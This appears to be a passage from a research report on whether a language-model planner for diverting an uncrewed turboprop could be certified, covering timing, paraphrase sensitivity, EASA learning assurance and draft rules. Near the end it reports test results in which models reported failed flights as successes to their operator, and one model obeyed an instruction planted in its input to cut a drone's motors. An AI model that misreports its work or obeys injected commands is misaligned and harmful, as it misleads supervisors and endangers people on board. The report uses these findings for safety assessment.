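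A cap can also cut a plan off halfway, for example after the step that starts a descent but before the turn away from high ground. Conventional software would have to reject any incomplete plan. Asking the model to be brief makes a cutoff less likely, but *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that such requests often reduce accuracy. A model trained to respect a token budget stayed far below it, using fewer than 50 of the 256 tokens allowed.

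A timeout gives a firmer limit. Conventional software starts a clock when it sends the prompt and switches to a default plan if no complete reply has arrived by the deadline. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) used this arrangement in a simulated car, with replies capped at 30 tokens and emergency braking or pulling over as possible fallbacks. It set each model's deadline to the slowest of 300 timed runs, which gave deadlines of 186, 250 and 613 milliseconds for the three models. The models still missed these deadlines occasionally once the whole system was running, so the slowest measured time was not the worst case, but the timeout handled the late replies.

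In the turboprop, a timeout turns a late plan into a missing plan. The hazard assessment has to cover missing plans anyway, and their effect may be only minor if the default is safe. The default could be an airport that the supervisor chose before the flight and updates along the way.

### The precedent of multicore processors

Aviation has already accepted one kind of component with variable timing. Avionics suppliers had begun adopting multicore processors by the early 2010s. The cores share memory and internal connections, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another even if the two never exchange data. EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) and the FAA's circular *AC 20-193* both warn that this interference could leave safety-critical software without enough time to finish.

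Both authorities still allow the processors. At Levels A and B, the FAA expects the applicant to identify every channel through which programs could interfere, show that the chosen protection works, and check that the software never needs more resources than the processor can supply. If the processor guarantees each program its share of time whatever the others do, the applicant can establish worst-case times by timing each program separately. Otherwise, the applicant needs to analyze the programs exposed to interference and confirm the results by testing with all the programs running at once. The FAA also suggests an independent "safety net" to detect and contain failures of the processor. The guidance thus allows timing to vary as long as the applicant can limit the variation and its effects.

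The guidance would apply directly to a planner that shared a processor with flight software. It covers a processor if any program on it is at Level A, B or C, so putting the planner at Level D would not exempt it. A language model can interfere severely with other programs because it reads its weights from memory for every token. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, report that this traffic can overwhelm time-critical tasks on computers where the graphics chip and the main processor share memory. Their scheduler keeps missed deadlines below 2 percent, which is a good rate for a robot but far too high for flight controls. Other programs can also delay a neural network. In tests for *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a small network with very regular timing missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four busy programs shared its core. The simplest solution is to give the planner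 its own computer and connect it to the flight software by an ordinary avionics databus.

### Small changes in wording

Repeatability helps only when the input is the same, and in flight it almost never is, because the fuel state, position and weather report differ every time. Engineers can still test conventional software effectively because they can see from the code which ranges of values it treats alike, and can test a few values from each. They also know where its behavior changes abruptly, such as the runway length below which the diversion program rejects an airport, because they set those thresholds themselves. When a language model passes a test, the result is evidence about one prompt, and it is unclear how far it extends to similar prompts.

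In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording instructions affected agents in a simulated household. They turned 226 instructions into 6,554 paraphrases, for example changing "put a book in sidetable" to "put a novel in the end table". Success rates fell by 21 to 52 percent relative to their original values. One model's rate dropped from 95.8 to 61.8 percent.

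Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance, although the models could generally interpret them. When asked directly, the seven-billion-parameter models matched a synonym to the right object nearly 80 percent of the time. During a task, the models trained on the household picked up a previously seen object in over 90 percent of cases when it was called by its usual name, but in only 20 to 56 percent when it was called by a synonym. An applicant therefore can't show that a planner will act correctly on a term by asking it what the term means. The largest model in the study had 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

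Larger models' plans can also vary with phrasing. *MobiAgent* (2026) compares two robot planners that both use GPT-5.4, on four tasks with three phrasings each. One planner wrote its steps freely, and it divided a rubbish-disposal task into six, twelve or three steps depending on the phrasing. The other chose steps from a fixed catalogue and produced twelve each time. Over the four tasks, the gap between the longest and shortest plan averaged 3.25 steps for the first planner and 1.0 for the second. The number of steps is a crude measure because plans of different lengths can have the same result, but the comparison suggests that a restricted set of commands makes plans more consistent.

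The evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant information makes models perform worse. In case studies from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), models that had planned correctly went wrong when their list of tools included some that looked relevant but could not do the job. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that adding a random sentence to each step reduced accuracy only slightly and inconsistently. The steps were in an artificial language, which probably made the extra sentence easy to ignore. An out-of-date runway notice in a briefing would probably be harder to ignore because it would look much like the current ones.

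Aircraft designers have an advantage over designers of household robots, because they control most of what the planner reads. Conventional software can give every fault message a fixed wording and every measurement a fixed place and unit. This would remove most of the variation in phrasing, although free-text remarks and a supervisor's typed requests would still vary. Numbers would also still vary, and because the model reads them as text, 999 kilograms of fuel looks quite different from 1,000. None of these experiments tested small changes in a sensor value, so an applicant would have to test them on its own planner.

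### A planner that is repeatably wrong

Suppose the applicant has done all this work. The turboprop's planner runs at temperature zero on its own computer, its inference engine has been proven repeatable, and a timer ensures that the aircraft has a plan within 16 seconds. But the planner treats the runway as dry when a report mentions standing water only in the remarks at the end. Every aircraft in the fleet will promptly choose the short, wet runway on every night with such a report.

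This planner meets two of the three parts of the FAA's definition, and its repeatability has practical value. Investigators could reproduce the mistake from the recorded prompt, and engineers could confirm that a correction works. Repeatability also answers the objection in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that repeating a test can't establish what a model does, because one run now shows what this planner does with that prompt. But repeatable output isn't necessarily correct. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always outputs zero would satisfy their definition of determinism.

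Repeatability can remove a defence against errors. If a planner makes random mistakes, an applicant can run it several times and take the most common answer, but a repeatable planner will give the same wrong answer each time. Using a second model may not help either. Yuan and colleagues found that different models sometimes justified a wrong action with the same reasoning, which was plausible from general knowledge but contradicted the aircraft's handbook.

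This planner lacks predictability. An engineer can work out from the requirements what a conventional diversion program will do when a runway is wet, then check that the program does it. The language model's weights also fix its answer completely, but the only practical way to learn that answer is to run the model. Engineers can make the form of the output predictable by allowing only listed commands and airports from the database, but they still can't work out from the requirements which of the permitted airports the model will choose.

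The second premise is therefore wrong about repeatability and timing, which engineers can supply with modest effort. It is still partly right, because the planner lacks stability and predictability, and neither freezing the model nor setting its temperature to zero provides them. The applicant needs evidence of how the planner will behave on untested prompts.

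## Learning assurance, and how far it reaches language models

Learning assurance is aviation's method for obtaining evidence of how a trained component will behave on untested inputs. EASA sets it out in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. The method extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. The applicant must show that the component performs at a stated level and maintains that performance on new data (generalisation) and in difficult conditions (robustness).

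The third premise of the argument against certification is that guidance of this kind does not extend to language models. EASA's worked example, a network that detects runways, indicates what a language model would have to match.

### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's process is W-shaped because it has two Vs. In the first, engineers prepare data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Conventional assurance still applies to the rest of the system and to the program that runs the model.

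The runway detector is part of a landing aid from the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose photographs the view ahead, a neural network locates the runway, and conventional software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. The pilot sees the result on a display, and the autopilot does not act on it.

Engineers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network has to work. They start with the conditions for the whole system, which here include altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. They then add parameters that matter only to a network processing camera images, such as brightness and contrast. Experts review the list and the range of each parameter.

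The ODD determines what data the engineers need. They write requirements for the origin, accuracy and labelling of the images, and for how well the images must cover the ODD. They can check coverage by dividing each parameter into ranges, so that the ODD becomes a grid of boxes, and counting the images in each box. Eight parameters with five ranges each would give 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes, many of them probably empty. When engineers evaluate the trained network, EASA expects them to cover all pairs of parameters, which is far easier because the same grid has only 700 such combinations (28 pairs with 25 combinations each).

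People then mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and others check the labels. The engineers divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for final verification. Daedalean had independent groups create the training and test data, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. It also included runways in the test set that the network had never seen. The engineers repeated the training on different subsets of the data to check that the result did not depend on a small part of it.

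Verification has to establish how much worse the network might perform in service than in development. EASA calls this difference the generalisation gap and asks for a limit on it of the following form:

probability that the gap is smaller than ε > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Statistical learning theory supplies one such limit:

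gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and d measures how flexible the type of model is, as the largest number of examples it could fit however they were labeled. If d is one million and N is ten million, the limit is about 0.55, so a network with a 1 percent error rate in development could have a 56 percent error rate in service. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks.

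Applicants can instead derive a limit from a large test set, whatever the size of the network. With 100,000 independent test images, the true error rate would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the measured one, at 99.9 percent confidence. This works only if the test images are a fair sample of the images the camera will capture in service. They must also come from many approaches, because successive frames from one approach are not independent.

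The engineers also test the network with sensor noise, fog, snow, images from outside the ODD, and images chosen to fool it. After converting the network for the aircraft's computer, they run the test set again and explain any differences. Valot and colleagues' error allowance can be used for this step.

In service, the system records data so that engineers can notice when conditions drift from those in the training data. They can compare the landing aid's output with satellite positions and, at some airports, with radio landing guidance. The system disables its output when an image looks unlike the training data or its estimated uncertainty is high.

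### The ODD as a substitute for traceability

An auditor can't trace a runway detector's requirements to its weights, but they can use the ODD to trace an operating condition to a parameter, then to a data requirement, a set of images and a test result. For example, an auditor who wants to know why the detector should work at dusk can find the dusk images and the network's error rate on them.

This trail shows how the network behaves but not why, and its value depends on how complete the list of parameters is. If nobody listed glare from standing water, the images may contain none, and the coverage figures will still look complete. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image.

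EASA leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for deriving the operational design domain (ODD). Werner, Christensen and colleagues first describe how people will use the system, tabulate its operating conditions, and identify which functions need a trained component. From these they derive the range and distribution of each ODD parameter, and then choose the network's inputs. When they applied the procedure to a collision-avoidance system, it produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same problem. They note that the procedure meets only some of EASA's objectives.

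Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical methods in MLEAP, a two-year project that EASA managed with European Union research funding. They found tools that help reveal gaps in a dataset, for example by plotting its main features in two or three dimensions to show empty areas. According to EASA's concept paper, the project's results indicate that engineers must judge completeness case by case, using several tools and usually extensive expert work. This means that much of the evidence is expert opinion, even for images.

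### ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard

EASA's concept paper is early guidance, and the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to supply the detailed process. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presents the process at the core of that standard and compares it with existing guidelines from aviation, the car industry and other fields. Only three of those guidelines cover more than half of its learning assurance objectives.

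The standard applies to a "machine-learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines this as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. For a language-model planner, the constituent would presumably include the model, the software that builds its prompts and the software that reads its replies. Existing standards still govern the system around the constituent. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the new standard also relies heavily on DO-178C and DO-254 for implementation.

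The objectives become more demanding as the possible effect on safety grows. The first issue has four main limits:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer.
- The model must not change after training.
- Applicants cannot use the standard if the safety assessment requires a level above DAL C.
- It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is addressing separately.

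EASA's concept paper sets the same limit of DAL C for supervised learning, and allows unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at DAL D. It also says applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning constituent. This appears to rule out Dmitriev and colleagues' proposal to build a DAL C sign detector from two DAL D networks, at least if both networks belong to the same constituent. EASA plans to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

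The standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced a public consultation on 1 August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and a committee meeting scheduled for 7 December. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, have a target date of June 2027. A second issue of the standard should cover more types of learning. Applicants can't rely on the standard as a means of compliance until authorities recognise it.

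### How far supervised systems have got

Daedalean's landing aid is one of the best-documented attempts at learning assurance. EASA and the company published a joint study in 2020, and an FAA report on the system, including flight tests, followed in May 2022. Neither project captured all the requirements of a real application, and the flight tests used uncertified graphics processors. EASA's example assumes that the system can contribute to hazardous failure conditions, which normally call for DAL B. The detector could therefore need a higher level than EASA's own ceiling allows, unless other equipment reduced its contribution to the risk.

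Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system is closer to a planner. It receives taxi instructions by radio, reads them back, plans a route and steers the aircraft along it, while a laser sensor scans for obstacles. The pilots must confirm the route before the aircraft moves, and they can take over at any time. The aircraft stops at each holding position unless it has instructions to continue. Boeing and EASA were still studying the system when the concept paper came out in 2024.

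Xwing went further towards an application, announcing in April 2023 that it had submitted a certification plan to the FAA for flying Cessna Caravan turboprops with no pilot on board, according to The Air Current's *Xwing is wading into the shallow end of deep learning AI* (2023). Machine learning had a limited role in taxiing, take-off and landing. Gariel, the company's chief technology officer, said Xwing used it in "very small and specific pieces" of the system, where existing methods offered no solution, and contrasted this with ChatGPT.

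More recent work is still preparation for approval. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) draws on EASA's concept paper and the consultation draft of ED-324. Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that EASA was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. Developers of a language-model planner would therefore be applying under a process that developers of much simpler networks have yet to complete.

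### A general-purpose language model in the same process

The present guidance does not cover the turboprop's planner, for several reasons. EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work under their full oversight, but not "advanced automation" such as the turboprop's. It also leaves large language models to later guidance, which EASA began to provide in its 2026 draft. In a language model's training, the next word in each text serves as the label, so an applicant under ED-324 might argue that the training is supervised. However, this label only shows what somebody wrote and doesn't establish whether a plan was safe. Developers also usually train their models further by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes.

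These are limits of scope, which committees can change. The more important question is whether a language model could meet the objectives if they applied to it.

The difficulties start with the ODD. Engineers can divide altitude or brightness into ranges, but they have no comparable way to divide up everything a weather remark or a supervisor's message might contain. Even if every fault message had a fixed wording, a turboprop with 200 possible messages would have 1,313,400 combinations of three, before counting weather, fuel and position. Covering only the pairs would take 19,900 tests, which is feasible in a simulator. Free text would still need a separate argument or have to be kept out of the prompt.

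Detecting unfamiliar inputs would also be harder. The landing aid can switch itself off when an image looks unlike its training data. A general-purpose model's training data includes almost every kind of text, so a similar check would seldom reject anything, even a report the planner could not handle. The applicant would need to base the check on the planner's ODD instead.

The next obstacle is that the applicant does not know what data the model was trained on. EASA's provisions for off-the-shelf models require the applicant to prepare only a test set and allow it to rely on the supplier's documentation for most of the training objectives. Where that documentation is inadequate, the objectives apply in full. Developers of large language models rarely document their training data in nearly enough detail. Ramos Silva and Burke point out that the W-shaped process assumes control over training,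 which they did not have because they used other companies' models. A contract could in principle give an applicant access to the developer's records, but it could not retroactively make the developer's data requirements match the needs of a turboprop.

Unknown training data also undermines the test set, which must share no examples with the training data. An engineer who based a test on a published accident report could not rule out that the model had been trained on it. The model might then choose the right airport because its training data included the investigators' conclusion. New, unpublished scenarios would reduce this problem, although they might still resemble published accidents.

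Even a perfectly independent test needs a right answer, but two good diversion plans may use different airports. The generalisation gap is undefined without an agreed measure of error. The applicant could score each plan against fixed conditions, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel to reach the runway and can stop on it. These checks would catch dangerous plans but not poor compromises between icing, distance and electrical load. A panel of pilots could judge those compromises, but the applicant would have to show that different panels reached similar verdicts.

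With a usable score, generalisation would be less of a special problem for language models than it first appears, because a limit based on a test set does not depend on the number of weights. The formula based on model size is useless for language models, but it is already useless for the runway detector too. If d were roughly the number of weights, a model with eight billion weights would need about a thousand trillion labelled examples to bring the limit down to 0.01. The planner's applicant would still lack a fair sample of future emergencies. Daedalean can photograph as many approaches as it can afford to fly, whereas generator failures in icing are rare and nobody knows the true mix of circumstances in which they will happen.

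EASA also expects the applicant to find and deactivate the unused functions of an off-the-shelf model. This makes sense for a model with separable parts, such as one output for runways and another for vehicles. A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so it has no separate part to deactivate.

The later steps cause fewer new problems. Engineers can verify a frozen model on the aircraft's computer by rerunning every test there. They can also record every prompt and reply in service. But they would have nothing like the satellite position to check each plan against, and diversions are too rare to provide much feedback.

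### A small model trained for one planning task

An applicant could avoid some of these problems by training a much smaller model only to choose diversion airports. It would take fault codes, fuel, position and coded weather, and score each airport in range. The applicant would control the training and know where every example came from. The ODD would be a list of parameters with ranges, like the runway detector's, and there would be no unrelated abilities to deactivate. If the model learned from labelled examples and the severity of its failure required no more than DAL C, it could fall within the first issue of ED-324.

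Fine-tuning an existing small language model would achieve less. EASA treats this as transfer learning, in which developers retrain a model for a new task. The data and training objectives apply to the new training, but the applicant must still analyze the original model's functions and deactivate those not in use. The applicant would control the final stage of training but still not know what the model had learned before it.

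A model trained from scratch needs many labelled diversions, and real flights provide few. One solution is to have a slow but trusted planning program solve millions of simulated emergencies, then train the model to reproduce its answers. EASA provides for these "surrogate models" and allows their test sets to come entirely from the program they imitate. The applicant must establish how accurate that program is and account for the uncertainty that the imitation adds.

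There is a precedent in the collision avoidance system ACAS X, which uses a table of precalculated advice that is too large to store easily on certified hardware. Researchers have used neural networks to compress the table, but a network alone loses some of the information. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called a Safety Net, that ensures the compressed data remains correct, which is possible because the full table is available to check against. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality, and that formal verification, runtime monitoring and limits built into the design each cover some of the objectives.

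A surrogate for diversion planning would inherit every mistake in the program it was trained to imitate. If that program could run on the aircraft in the roughly ten seconds a language model takes, the applicant would have little reason to replace it with a network. Training on pilots' decisions instead would avoid copying a program, but it would bring back the disagreement over which airport is right.

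The small model would also lack most of the abilities that make a language model attractive as a planner. It could not interpret an unusual remark in a weather report, understand a request from the supervisor, or handle a combination of faults outside its ODD. It would have to hand over to the supervisor or to a default plan in those cases, which include the emergencies in which an operator would most want help with planning.

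## What aviation authorities have said about language models

According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the only regulatory guidance that addresses language models is the draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. The draft allows a large general-purpose model to have a role in an aircraft only if the worst hazard it can contribute to is a slight degradation in safety. The third premise, that guidance on machine learning does not cover language models, is therefore no longer strictly true, but the draft does little to help certify a planner that decides where an aircraft diverts.

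### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 0 covers systems that process information without any link to a decision. The turboprop's planner could belong to any of the other three levels, depending on how much it did by itself.

| Level | What the system does | The turboprop's planner at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Supports a person's decision | Compares the airports, and a person chooses one |
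| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically, under human oversight | Sends a route to the autopilot while a person follows each step and can stop it |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Diverts the aircraft while its supervisor is busy with others, or while nobody is watching |

The 2024 issue of the concept paper stopped at Level 2. The new draft adds Level 3, along with reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which programs reason from explicit rules. Ramos Silva and Burke think their drone system would most likely be at Level 3A, "safeguarded advanced automation". EASA illustrates that level with an operator supervising a fleet of unmanned aircraft, which also describes the turboprop and its supervisor.

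The AI level describes the role that people have, while the DAL depends on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 3 system that adjusts the cabin lights may need no assurance, while a Level 1 system that recommends an unsuitable runway could contribute to a crash. Ryan describes a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare their options, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company says. That puts the system at Level 1, but its DAL would still depend on how much harm bad advice could do. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

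### Language models as off-the-shelf components

Ramos Silva and Burke explain that EASA's draft classifies large general-purpose models as off-the-shelf components, which the applicant buys ready-made, because users cannot control how the models were designed. Under the draft, such a model's assurance level can be no higher than DAL D, and the model must not contribute to any hazard above a slight degradation.

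These conditions differ in designs with redundancy, such as Dmitriev and colleagues' DAL C sign detector, which is made of two DAL D networks. Otherwise they look like the same rule, since DAL D is already the level for failures that reduce safety only slightly. Under the first condition alone, an applicant could try the sign detector's approach and place a DAL D language model inside a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The second condition restricts this, but how far depends on what "contribute" means.

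Suppose conventional software checks each of the turboprop's diversion plans and rejects any runway that is too short. A crash would then require both a bad plan and a checker failure. On a strict reading, the design is unacceptable because the planner still contributes to a catastrophic hazard. On a more lenient reading, preventing the crash is entirely the checker's job, and the planner's mistakes only cause rejected plans, a minor nuisance.

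Ramos Silva and Burke take the lenient view. They conclude that any safety claim for an operational version of their system would have to rest on an assured monitor and an assured means of stopping the aircraft, not on the model. They add that neither is assured in their prototype. The lenient reading also fits better with the rest of the draft, which describes an independent oversight system that can overrule the AI in highly automated operations. There would be less reason to include such a system if having it never changed what the AI was allowed to do.

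Even on this reading, the applicant gets no credit for having a good planner. Suppose a diversion is needed once in 10,000 flight hours, and a wrong choice that gets past the checker always destroys the aircraft. If the applicant must assume that every plan is bad, the checker can let through no more than one bad plan in 100,000:

one diversion per 10,000 hours × every plan bad × 1 in 100,000 missed = 10⁻⁹ per hour

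If the applicant could claim that only one plan in 100 is bad, the checker could miss one in every 1,000 bad plans and still meet the same target. A checker that good might be feasible for runway length, but much less so for the trade-off between ice, distance and electrical load.

The draft does not rule out language models for less critical work. A language model could summarise the turboprop's faults for the supervisor, or rank a list of airports that conventional software had already found to be safe. A poor ranking would waste time and fuel but would not endanger the aircraft if the list was correct.

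The rule is less clear for a company that trains its own language model. EASA treats these models as off-the-shelf components because the user has no control over the design process. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that certifies an aircraft with its own model and can open its training records to an auditor. An aircraft maker that fine-tunes a purchased model is in between, because it controls only the last stage of training. The small diversion model trained from scratch is neither large nor general-purpose, so the rule would not cover it.

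### Credit for a net safety benefit

A strict limit also does harm if it keeps out a language model that would have prevented accidents. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, either by reducing existing risks or by allowing improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve. An authority could take such a benefit into account by accepting a component developed one level below what the severity of its failure would normally require. For example, a warning system whose failure would be classified as major could be developed to DAL D instead of DAL C.

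This would do little to help a language model if the draft kept its other condition. A planner would need the reduction only if its failure were worse than minor, and the draft excludes any such planner, whatever its DAL. A planner whose failure was only minor would already be at DAL D, and the next level down, DAL E, is only for functions with no effect on safety.

The applicant would also have to show a real benefit by comparing the accidents the planner prevented with those it caused. The result depends heavily on what help would be available without the planner. A private pilot alone in cloud with a failed generator may have no other help, so even an imperfect adviser could improve the pilot's chances. On the turboprop, the planner would have to do better than the default airport that the supervisor chose before the flight. EASA also insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations",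 so an applicant could not use a benefit in ordinary flights to offset a new way of losing the aircraft.

### The proposed European rules

EASA's formal rulemaking is separate from its concept papers and further behind. In November 2025, EASA published draft rules for public comment in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. It describes them as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Ryan, they set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them.

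The proposal would not help the turboprop's maker, because it stops at Level 2 and the aircraft's planner belongs to Level 3. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, bases the work on the 2024 concept paper, which left large language models for later.

EASA also seems not to have settled how to classify language models. A diagram Waller presented in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* appears to give them as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based methods. EASA's September 2026 paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities instead lists them as a separate emerging technology. The classification matters because the 2024 concept paper sets different DAL limits for different kinds of learning.

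Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. If EASA keeps them that way, it may have to rewrite the restriction on language models before making it a rule. The natural replacement would be a limit on any component whose design the applicant cannot control. This limit would apply to a purchased image classifier as well as to a chatbot, and it would be easier to satisfy because a supplier could meet it by opening its records.

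Progress has been slow. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period on EASA's first proposal, but comments did not close until March 2026. According to Ryan, EASA had still not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that this second proposal was planned for 2026, but EASA had not published it by September.

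### The link to the EU AI Act

EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that they "shall be taken into account" when the EU adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. The duty therefore falls on those who write aviation rules, and it will affect manufacturers only through the resulting rules.

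The EU widened this duty in 2026. The European Parliament (2026) approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June, and it became Regulation 2026/1744, which adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The aim, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is to apply the high-risk requirements consistently across civil aviation.

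Human oversight is the requirement most likely to affect the turboprop. At Level 3, the user may be absent or have little opportunity to intervene. Because the rules only have to take the requirement into account, EASA could plausibly accept oversight of the whole operation instead of a person checking each decision. It would still have to explain how someone supervising several aircraft can oversee a choice they have no time to rework. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. An applicant would find both questions hard to answer for a generator failure at night.

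The wording also covers only safety components. An applicant that had kept its planner within the draft's limits could argue that the planner is not a safety component, because its worst effect is a slight degradation.

### The United States and other countries

The FAA set out its general approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which finish training before they enter service, from learning systems, which continue to change in use. It also calls for the FAA and industry to gain experience with lower-risk applications before moving to more critical ones.

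A language model with frozen weights is a learned system, which is the easier kind to assure. This classification becomes less clear if the planner keeps notes. For example, if the software adds a summary of every past diversion to the prompt, the planner's choices could change from month to month even though its weights stay the same. An applicant that wanted the authority to treat the planner as a learned system would need to freeze the notes as well, or control each change to them as it would a software update.

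In November 2026, Ramos Silva and Burke still cited the 2024 roadmap as the FAA's guidance. They write that EASA's draft is the only guidance on language models. If so, an applicant in the United States, Britain, Canada, Brazil or China would have to negotiate terms for its own project. This might allow a more flexible agreement than EASA's draft, but the applicant would have to work out what evidence was sufficient, with no assurance that the authority would accept it. EASA's limit would also matter to manufacturers outside Europe, because an aircraft needs EASA's approval before European operators can register it there.

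### Which of these texts are binding

All the texts that discuss AI assurance in detail are non-binding, and the laws contain little about how to assure a language model.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's third concept paper | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Nobody |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments pending in September | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Law | Those who write EU aviation rules |
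| Regulation 2026/1744 | Law | The same people, for seven more articles |
| FAA roadmap | Statement of approach | Nobody |
| Section 25.1309 | US regulation | Applicants for large aeroplanes |

The rule in the last row applies to a language-model planner even if no text mentions AI. The applicant has no accepted means of complying with that rule, and a concept paper cannot provide one until an authority adopts it.

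Draft guidance can still become binding on an individual project through special conditions, which the FAA and EASA can write when existing rules do not adequately cover a novel design feature. These conditions become part of the aircraft's certification basis. An official writing them for a language-model planner would probably start from the draft guidance, because it contains the only published terms. EASA also encourages authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants, which a manufacturer could use to find out how the authority would interpret "contribute".

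### Whether the evidence supports the limit

The best argument for DAL D is that it is roughly the highest level at which someone outside the model's developer could hope to assemble the evidence. Above Level D, an applicant needs evidence about a component's internals or its training, and the buyer of a language model has neither. At Level D, a buyer can do most of the testing without the developer's help, although the objectives for parameter data remain an obstacle.

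Test results don't provide much support for a higher limit either. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, nearly all in simulation, and 124 failed. Some of the failures came from defects in the researchers' software, and a failed mission is not necessarily a dangerous one. But the models' reports to the operator listed half of the failed flights as successes. This is a serious weakness in a component whose mistakes people are supposed to catch, because a supervisor who trusted the report would have no reason to look further.

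One reason to see the limit as a precaution is that it treats all large general-purpose models alike. In one set of simulated trials, the text that the models read included a planted instruction to cut the motors. Grok 4.20 followed it in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and refused every time with the mode on. EASA's draft sets the same limit for both versions, and no test result could raise it for the better one. EASA says elsewhere that assurance should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. A fixed limit follows that principle when it restricts the effects a failure may have, but it doesn't allow greater reliance on a system when the evidence for it is stronger.

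The DAL D limit was not derived from a measured failure rate, and could not have been, because a DAL is not a failure rate. EASA also had few options, since DAL E would have excluded language models from any function that affects safety, and DAL C would have treated them like supervised models with documented training data. DAL D was the lowest level that allowed any safety-related use, so it is a sensible place to start, but choosing it doesn't show that language models can never justify a higher level.

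On balance, the evidence supports a limit for models whose development the applicant cannot examine, and EASA applied the same limit to every such model as a precaution. An applicant today cannot produce the evidence that DAL C requires. Other evidence might still be adequate, such as a developer's complete training records or a very long record of correct plans in unpublished scenarios. EASA could keep the present limit as a default and state what an applicant would have to show to exceed it. This would protect passengers equally well if the requirements were strict enough, and it would give developers a reason to keep the records that auditors need.

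The third premise of the wider argument against certification still holds, but in a weaker form. EASA's draft covers language models, but it provides no way to approve one, based on its own assurance, for a decision that could destroy the aircraft. An applicant could try to persuade an authority with test results for the planner itself, or leave the planner at DAL D and make something else responsible for stopping its mistakes.

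## How much reliability testing can demonstrate

The fourth premise is that testing cannot show the required reliability. An applicant who can't trace a model's weights to requirements or examine its training records must rely mainly on test results. How much testing the applicant needs depends on the severity of the failure condition.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a planner has the same unknown probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

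(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

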